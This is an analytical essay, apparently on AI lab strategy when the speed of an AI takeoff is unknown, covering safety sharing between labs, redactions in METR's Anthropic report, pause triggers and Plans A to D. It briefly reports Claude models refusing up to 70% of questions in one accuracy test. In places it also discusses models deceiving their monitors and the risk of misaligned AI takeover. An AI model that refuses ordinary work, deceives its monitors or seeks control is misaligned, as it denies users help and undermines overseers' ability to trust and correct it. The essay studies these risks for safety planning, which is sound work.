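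This suggests that labs should publish capability measurements now and be more careful about publishing them near the end of takeoff. But the model leaves out agreements between rivals. Labs in a joint slowdown would still need to let inspectors see detailed measurements, especially in a fast takeoff.

### Why a fast takeoff favours sharing early

A safety method protects a rival only after the rival has tested it and put it into use. Suppose testing and deployment take four months (an invented figure) and a lab shares the method on the day takeoff begins. In a three-year takeoff, the method protects the rival's systems for 32 of the 36 months. In a six-month takeoff, it protects them for two months, and a three-month takeoff ends before the rival can use it.

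A gradual takeoff also gives labs time to find out which methods work. If a monitor that worked at one lab fails at another, the labs can learn why, fix it and share the improved version. In a fast takeoff, rivals would have to rely on whatever they already had, and they might reasonably distrust a method that a competitor offered in the last weeks of a race.

Sharing early should also hurt the lab that shares less. Bostrom argues that if advanced AI is still far off, anything a lab publishes now would probably have spread by the final stage anyway. A lab could therefore be open at first and close up later. But he notes that if a lab can stop being open, others can't be sure they will share in the benefits of advanced AI. He adds that it may be harder to go from open to closed than from closed to open.

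A lab may also become less willing to share as a decisive prize gets closer. In the worked example, a lab accepts a 10-point drop in its chance of winning when its e is 0.3, but almost no drop once e rises to 0.9. If a lab wants its rivals to have its best safety methods during takeoff, it should make binding promises to share them while it still cares less about beating those rivals.

Safety methods that labs share early may not work on models much more capable than today's. Secure data centres, a common format for incident reports, and contacts between the people who would need to act on those reports should stay useful for longer. Labs could also agree in advance to send one another any important safety discovery within a day, and complete the legal work before it is needed. In a fast takeoff, this would be more useful than a large library of old methods, though each lab would still need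 time to check what it received.

### What labs have shared

The most generous promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and help it instead. The charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Under some current forecasts, more than one lab would meet that condition, and the charter gives no rule for choosing which to help. In a fast takeoff, even a lab that wanted to keep the promise might spend most of the available time negotiating how to do so.

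OpenAI also wrote in its charter that it expected to publish less of its research in future for safety and security reasons, but that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. This is close to Bostrom's plan of starting open and closing later, except that safety research stays open.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had all signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. Such information can make rivals safer while revealing little about how to train a better model, so this should be among the easiest kinds of sharing to sustain. But the members exchange it privately, so outsiders can't easily judge how much they share. No Chinese labs were members, although a US lab has as much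 to fear from an accident in China as from one at home.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but made more mistakes.

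The exercise supports Bostrom's view that outsiders can notice problems a lab has missed or got used to. Neither company gave up much by taking part, since both were already selling these models to the public. By the time they published the results in late August, OpenAI had released GPT-5. A delay of a few weeks matters little when models improve gradually, but in a fast takeoff such tests would need to cover unreleased models, which labs are much more reluctant to show a competitor.

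The labs began to share more sensitive measurements in 2026. After OpenAI published the trend in its pretraining loss in November, Kaplan published Anthropic's and noted that labs rarely share such data. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare how fast the two curves fall but not how low they are.

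A lab that shares its loss curves reveals relatively little to rivals. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index were 130, 133 and 140. A rival that saw only the loss would have missed that progress and learned nothing about how Anthropic achieved it. For the same reason, the curves are less useful for judging how close takeoff is.

Publishing safety methods is also part of the example Amodei wants Anthropic to set for other companies. He admits that Anthropic speeds up the field by staying in the lead to have more influence. If so, some of the safety research Anthropic shares only makes up for danger the company has added.

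### The redactions in METR's report

Evidence about capability can be hard to share, as METR's November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows. Mowshowitz says the data METR saw included forecasts for a future model, but Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic could redact anything in the report that was not already public. It told METR that the redactions, which covered most of the best evidence, were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

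The stated reason for the redactions is plausible. A rival that learned which training methods had worked, or how Anthropic divided its chips, could avoid months of failed experiments. This would make the race closer, which is the danger Bostrom warned about. But the same information is commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have reason to hide it even if it didn't care about safety. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions it would have made for safety alone.

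Anthropic has also refused to give the missing evidence to the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company about the redactions in late November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that it could not supply the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee does not train AI models, so the danger is that the information would leak. Anthropic could reduce that danger by letting a few members or their advisers read the report without taking copies.

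Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but prefers a redacted report to none. He suggests that the US Congress should demand the full version.

Results are usually safer to share than the methods behind them, but Anthropic was cautious about a result too. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In a private version that METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

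The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but didn't show how uncertain the company was. Learning that the figure might be 2.1 instead of 1.9 would hardly have helped a rival build a better model. The rival might have invested more in automating its own research, but the public version already gave it reason to do that. The uncertainty mattered more to a government trying to judge whether takeoff had begun.

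The November report was fairly open about what it left out, compared with earlier practice. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February risk report, lists no specific redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on. But the February report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details. Readers are less likely to notice an unmarked omission than a redaction, even though an omission can hide just as much.

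An outside organisation can also share evidence that labs will not show one another. Bostrom suggested that a trusted neutral party could monitor progress at different projects and help them coordinate at critical moments. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a similar plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company, then combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. Combining the results would make it harder to trace a finding to one lab.

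Publishing an average would protect secrets less well if only a few labs took part. Suppose AI had made research 1.5 times as fast at one lab and 2.5 times as fast at another, and METR published the average, 2. Each lab could use its own figure to work out the other's. METR could avoid this by publishing a wide range instead, and governments could still see from it whether research was speeding up.

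## What should a lab do when it does not know the takeoff speed?

A lab has to choose a safety strategy before it knows how long takeoff will last. One to three years is a reasonable guess based on evidence from 2026, but six months and a decade are both possible. Planning for the most likely length can be a mistake, because the lab's efforts may matter much more in a less likely case.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates how likely a timeline scenario is from how much good a strategy would do if it happened, which it calls "leverage", and multiplies the two. The same method works for takeoff speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project would lower the risk of disaster by six percentage points in a fast takeoff and one point in a gradual one. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 20%, the project lowers the overall risk by two points, and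 1.2 of them come from the fast takeoff, even though the lab thinks it unlikely.

### Preparing early or waiting for warnings

Suppose a lab can either start preparing for dangerous systems now or wait for warning signs and respond to them. The table gives invented probabilities of avoiding disaster.

| | Gradual takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare early | 50% | 20% |
| Wait for warning signs | 60% | 5% |

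Waiting is better in a gradual takeoff because the lab can work on the problems that actually appear. In a fast takeoff, the warnings come too late to be much use. If p is the chance of a fast takeoff, preparing early succeeds with probability 0.5 − 0.3p and waiting succeeds with probability 0.6 − 0.55p, so preparing early is better when p exceeds 40%. A lab that puts p at 45% should prepare early even though it thinks a gradual takeoff is more likely.

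The 60% figure depends on the lab always noticing the warnings. If the lab misses them, we assume it does no better than it would in a fast takeoff.

| Chance of missing the warnings | Waiting succeeds in a gradual takeoff | Preparing is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 5% | 57% | 33% |
| 10% | 55% | 23% |
| 15% | 52% | 10% |
| 20% | 49% | 0% |

So a lab with a one-in-five chance of missing the warnings should prepare early even if it is certain that takeoff will be gradual.

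The threshold also depends on how good the outcome would be if the lab avoided disaster. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because earlier automation would make a few people more likely to seize power. A fast takeoff could bring the same danger. If success in a fast takeoff were worth only 70% as much as success in a gradual one, the threshold in the first table would rise from 40% to 49%.

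Most labs can do some of both. Suppose a lab makes the cheapest preparations now and keeps the rest of its safety budget until it sees warnings. If this mixed strategy succeeds 58% of the time in a gradual takeoff and 15% of the time in a fast one, it is the best of the three whenever p is between 17% and 62%. If a lab is very unsure about takeoff speed, its p is probably in that range.

### Where extra safety work changes most

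Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, think a gradual takeoff would probably go better than a fast one, so they recommend that people push for it whenever they can. In a gradual takeoff, safety researchers would have a much clearer idea of the systems they were trying to make safe, which could make their work several times as valuable. Public concern might also produce hundreds of times as much safety work. Because a gradual takeoff would attract so much work later, they think today's safety research should generally focus on a fast one.

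The size of this effect depends on how quickly extra work becomes less useful. Suppose each doubling of total safety work adds the same amount to the chance of solving alignment, a natural assumption for someone who has little idea how hard the problem is. If a fast takeoff gets 100 units of work and a gradual one gets 10,000, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much in the fast one. With these invented numbers, researchers should aim their work at a fast takeoff unless they think it has less than about a 1% chance of happening.

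Cotton-Barratt and Ord warn against using the same reasoning to choose an overall strategy, because the strategy can affect how fast takeoff is. They give the example of AI modelled on the brain. It would be hard to understand and control, so someone who took a fast takeoff for granted would avoid it. But it might also be bad at improving its own design, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. A lab today faces a similar decision about how much of its research to automate. If it assumes a fast takeoff is coming anyway and automates everything to keep up, it may help cause one.

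The total amount of safety work can also be misleading. In a gradual takeoff, many alignment problems will appear in weaker systems that companies are trying to sell, so the industry will work on them for commercial reasons. The people most worried about catastrophe would then do the most good by predicting which problems the industry will neglect. Suppose 9,950 of the 10,000 units of work go to faults that customers notice, and 50 to models that hide what they are doing. If hidden faults cause disasters, an extra unit of work on them is worth twice as much as an extra unit in the fast takeoff.

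Companies have a reason to neglect hidden faults, since they can satisfy customers by training a model until its problems stop showing. Some research also takes years, no matter how many people work on it. If a method takes six years to develop and takeoff lasts five, a lab that starts work when takeoff begins will not have the method in time.

This makes Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice too simple for a lab. A lab can see which faults its product teams already fix, so it should assign its specialist safety staff to the rest. Work on models that deceive their monitors would be useful whether takeoff is fast or slow.

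### Plans A to D

How much safety work a lab can do also depends on who is willing to slow down. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorted safety plans by the political will behind them and the lead time available, and labeled them with letters. Later work uses the same labels.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and Chinese governments | About a decade | A verified deal to prevent runaway self-improvement |
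| B | The US government, without a deal | The US lead over China, plus any delay it can impose on China | Develop AI as slowly as possible without losing |
| C | The leading lab | Part of a lead of 1–12 months | Pause at the most useful moment |
| D | A safety team whose lab will not slow down | Very little | Do what it can while training continues |

In the AI Futures Project's version of Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Even with this slowdown, change would feel very fast to most people.

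*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends that a lab following Plan C keep improving its AI until the system is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, then pause to make it trustworthy enough to do so. Pausing at that point lets the lab get the most help from AI. The lab should save some of its lead, because the AI systems that take over the research will also need time to proceed safely. It should pause earlier if it has an unusually large lead, and perhaps if its methods for controlling AI stop working.

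Poor security can also be a reason to slow down early. If China's progress depends mostly on stolen American models and methods, an American lab that slows down also slows China, so the lab loses little of its lead.

The roadmap's preparation phase ends when AI has made research labour about three times as productive. Cotra's very rough estimate for Anthropic today is ten times, so the company has probably reached this point even if her estimate is three times too high.

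Plan C is a way to use limited time well, but it isn't meant to be safe. The roadmap says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. A lab following this plan should therefore also try to make Plans A and B possible, for example by using AI to design ways to verify a treaty or to demonstrate dangers to governments. This matters more if takeoff may be fast, because governments would have little time to negotiate once it began.

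### Measures that help in most cases

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues that a plan should not fail because one of its assumptions is wrong. It lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, though it considers that plan the best from any frontier company. If eight independent conditions each had a 90% chance of being true, all eight would be true only 43% of the time. If each condition had a backup that worked half the time, the plan would succeed 66% of the time. Backups can therefore help more than improving a plan's strongest parts.

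Security for model weights is useful at almost any takeoff speed. A lab can't use its lead to pause if a rival has stolen its best model, and a stolen model can be dangerous even if alignment turns out to be easy. Strong security takes months to build, so a lab that waits for signs of a fast takeoff will probably finish too late. The main drawbacks are the expense and the inconvenience to researchers, and the lab won't much regret either if takeoff is gradual.

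Outside evaluators are also useful in most cases, but their value depends on what they can see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an October review that relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. If it had used the veto, the public might never have known that the review existed. METR had far more access for its November assessment of research acceleration, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Those terms are better, although readers saw less of the evidence.

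Measuring how much AI speeds up research takes few resources and helps a lab choose between its other options. In the first example, a lab that put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40% would succeed 38% of the time whether it prepared or waited. Learning the speed in time to prepare would raise that to 44%, because the lab could then choose correctly for either speed, but a measurement that came too late would bring no gain.

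Pauses agreed in advance are useful mainly because they save time. Labs may find it easier to promise a pause that starts only under certain conditions, since they don't have to give up anything yet. But more conditions give labs more to argue about and more ways to avoid stopping. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked labs in June to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. Since AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, labs could disagree for months about whether that condition had been met. A numerical condition would be harder to dispute.

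Racing to extend a lead is much less robust. It makes sense only if the lead would be decisive, the lab is safer than its rivals, and the rivals don't speed up in response.

### Which signals should trigger action?

A trigger is a measurement or event that commits a lab to act. It should distinguish a fast takeoff from a gradual one early enough to be useful.

| Signal | What it suggests | How early it appears | Who can see it |
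|---|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating with research chips held fixed | Software alone can sustain a fast takeoff | Perhaps months before the fastest growth | The lab and its evaluators |
| AI chooses research directions as well as top researchers do | People no longer limit the pace | Near the start of the fastest growth | The lab and its evaluators |
| New gains depend on building more chips and power stations | A gradual takeoff | Possibly years ahead | The lab, its suppliers and partly the public |
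| AI causes small accidents in ordinary use | People may get time to learn from failures | Unpredictable | Almost everyone |
| National output grows much faster | Takeoff is well advanced | Probably too late | Everyone |

The research speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic is consistent with either a slow or a fast takeoff, because the pace of progress can double once in both. A second doubling that took much less time than the first, without many more chips, would be stronger evidence of a fast takeoff.

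An inconclusive signal can still change what a lab should do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%, and that a certain signal would appear in 80% of fast takeoffs and 30% of gradual ones. If the signal appears, the chance of a fast takeoff rises to 53%, above the 40% threshold in the first example. If it doesn't appear by the expected date, the chance falls to 11%.

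Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress shows how a trigger works in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on what its existing models had done. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements can both be true because the first counted expected progress. Counting expected progress gives an earlier warning, which is valuable if takeoff may be fast, but it relies more on the company's own judgment.

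Anthropic (2026) describes the policy containing this threshold as voluntary. Three new versions of the policy took effect between late April and early July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes so quickly, but a lab could also use it to move a threshold it was about to cross. It would be safer if revisions that loosen a threshold took effect only after a delay and after outside evaluators had commented on them.

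凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want limits on superintelligence that depend on how its abilities compare with people's. A developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further. This would address danger directly, but someone would have to notice in time that a model had crossed the threshold. The waiting period Amodei proposes would apply to every significantly more capable model, so it relies less on recognising which models are dangerous.

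Amodei has said that Anthropic's own 14-day wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic could decide now how the wait will grow. As an illustration, it could rise to 30 days if AI tripled the overall pace of progress, and to 90 days if AI made progress five times as fast. With a fixed schedule, the company would not have to debate the length of the wait each time research sped up.

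A trigger also works only if someone has the authority and willingness to act on it. A lab's leaders can act fastest but have the most to lose by stopping. Evaluators can warn of danger but usually can't stop the work. Governments can stop every lab in their territory, though they may not act until there is a frightening accident. *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests, with low confidence, that warning events are roughly on track to scare governments into an agreement like Plan A. In a fast takeoff, such an agreement could come too late. The lab could instead have work stop by default when the trigger is met, unless a named group that includes outsiders agrees to continue.

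### Can a lab choose the belief that suits it?

A lab that wants to keep developing AI can use either forecast of takeoff speed to justify it. It can argue that a fast takeoff would let the winner dominate everyone else, so stopping is too risky, or that a gradual takeoff would bring warnings, so it doesn't need to stop yet. Nobody can prove either forecast wrong beforehand, and a lab's staff may sincerely believe the one that suits the company.

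A lab may want investors to think that its AI is rapidly improving itself, and regulators to think that the danger is distant, so one check is to compare what it tells each group. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, although Brinsa notes that the private version left room for a higher figure. By November, the company was telling investors that it had met the threshold. METR's findings and the progress since August could explain the change, so it isn't evidence of bad faith, but the comparison gives outsiders specific questions to ask.

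A lab can publish its probability for each takeoff speed, with dates and measurable predictions, so that outsiders can score them later. It should also say what it would do if it held the opposite belief. If it would do the same thing, its belief about takeoff speed isn't the reason for its strategy. And it should use the same forecast to estimate both the benefits of winning the AI race and the risk of losing control. Scoring forecasts works poorly in a fast takeoff, because the results may arrive after the important decisions, but the other two checks can be done immediately.

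### When alignment difficulty matters more

People who agree about takeoff speed can still favor different strategies because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Suppose that AI makes safety research three times as fast during takeoff or a pause. A one-year takeoff then allows three years' worth of work at today's pace, a three-year takeoff allows nine, and a ten-year pause allows 30. The table uses these invented numbers.

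| Work needed, at today's pace | One-year takeoff | Three-year takeoff | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Enough time | Enough time | Enough time |
| 6 years | Too little | Enough time | Enough time |
| 20 years | Too little | Too little | Enough time |
| 100 years | Too little | Too little | Too little |

Whether takeoff takes one year or three changes the result only in the second row. If alignment is easy, labs can manage at either speed, and if it is very hard, they won't have enough time at either.

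*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly explains opinions of Anthropic by how hard people think the problems are. The company looks very good to someone who thinks they are difficult but within reach of its methods, while the outlook for every lab is grim to someone who thinks they are much harder. Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk places him near the second row, while Lifland, who thinks many years are necessary, is closer to the third. *We're not ready*, an earlier essay, leaves open whether even decades of preparation would be enough, partly because nobody can predict when the necessary breakthroughs will come.

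People who take the risk of extinction very seriously also disagree about whether ten years would be enough, even with human-level AI to help. Optimists expect a very large amount of AI labour to solve most of the problem. Pessimists think some of the work is closer to philosophy, that people can hand over only part of it to AI, and that it will take a long time whoever does it. They also doubt that labs would use the ten years well. Some would consider even a thousand years of careful research worthwhile, given what humanity could lose.

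A thousand-year pause is unlikely, so even a pessimist might decide that a ten-year pause is the best realistic goal. By the leverage argument, if there is a 15% chance that alignment needs far more time than anyone could obtain, a lab can do little about that case and should concentrate on the other 85%. But if a treaty could provide the extra time, the same argument favours working on the treaty.

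A fast takeoff could also increase the amount of safety work needed while reducing the time available for it. Forethought points out that the most practical ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones and help train them. These methods work less well when capability rises quickly, because the gap between the weaker and stronger models is wider.

A lab needs triggers based on how hard it is to make AI safe, as well as triggers based on takeoff speed. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Outsiders can check a promise like this only if the lab says beforehand what evidence would convince it. For example, it could commit to stopping if the same kind of deception reappeared in two successive models after its researchers thought they had fixed it.
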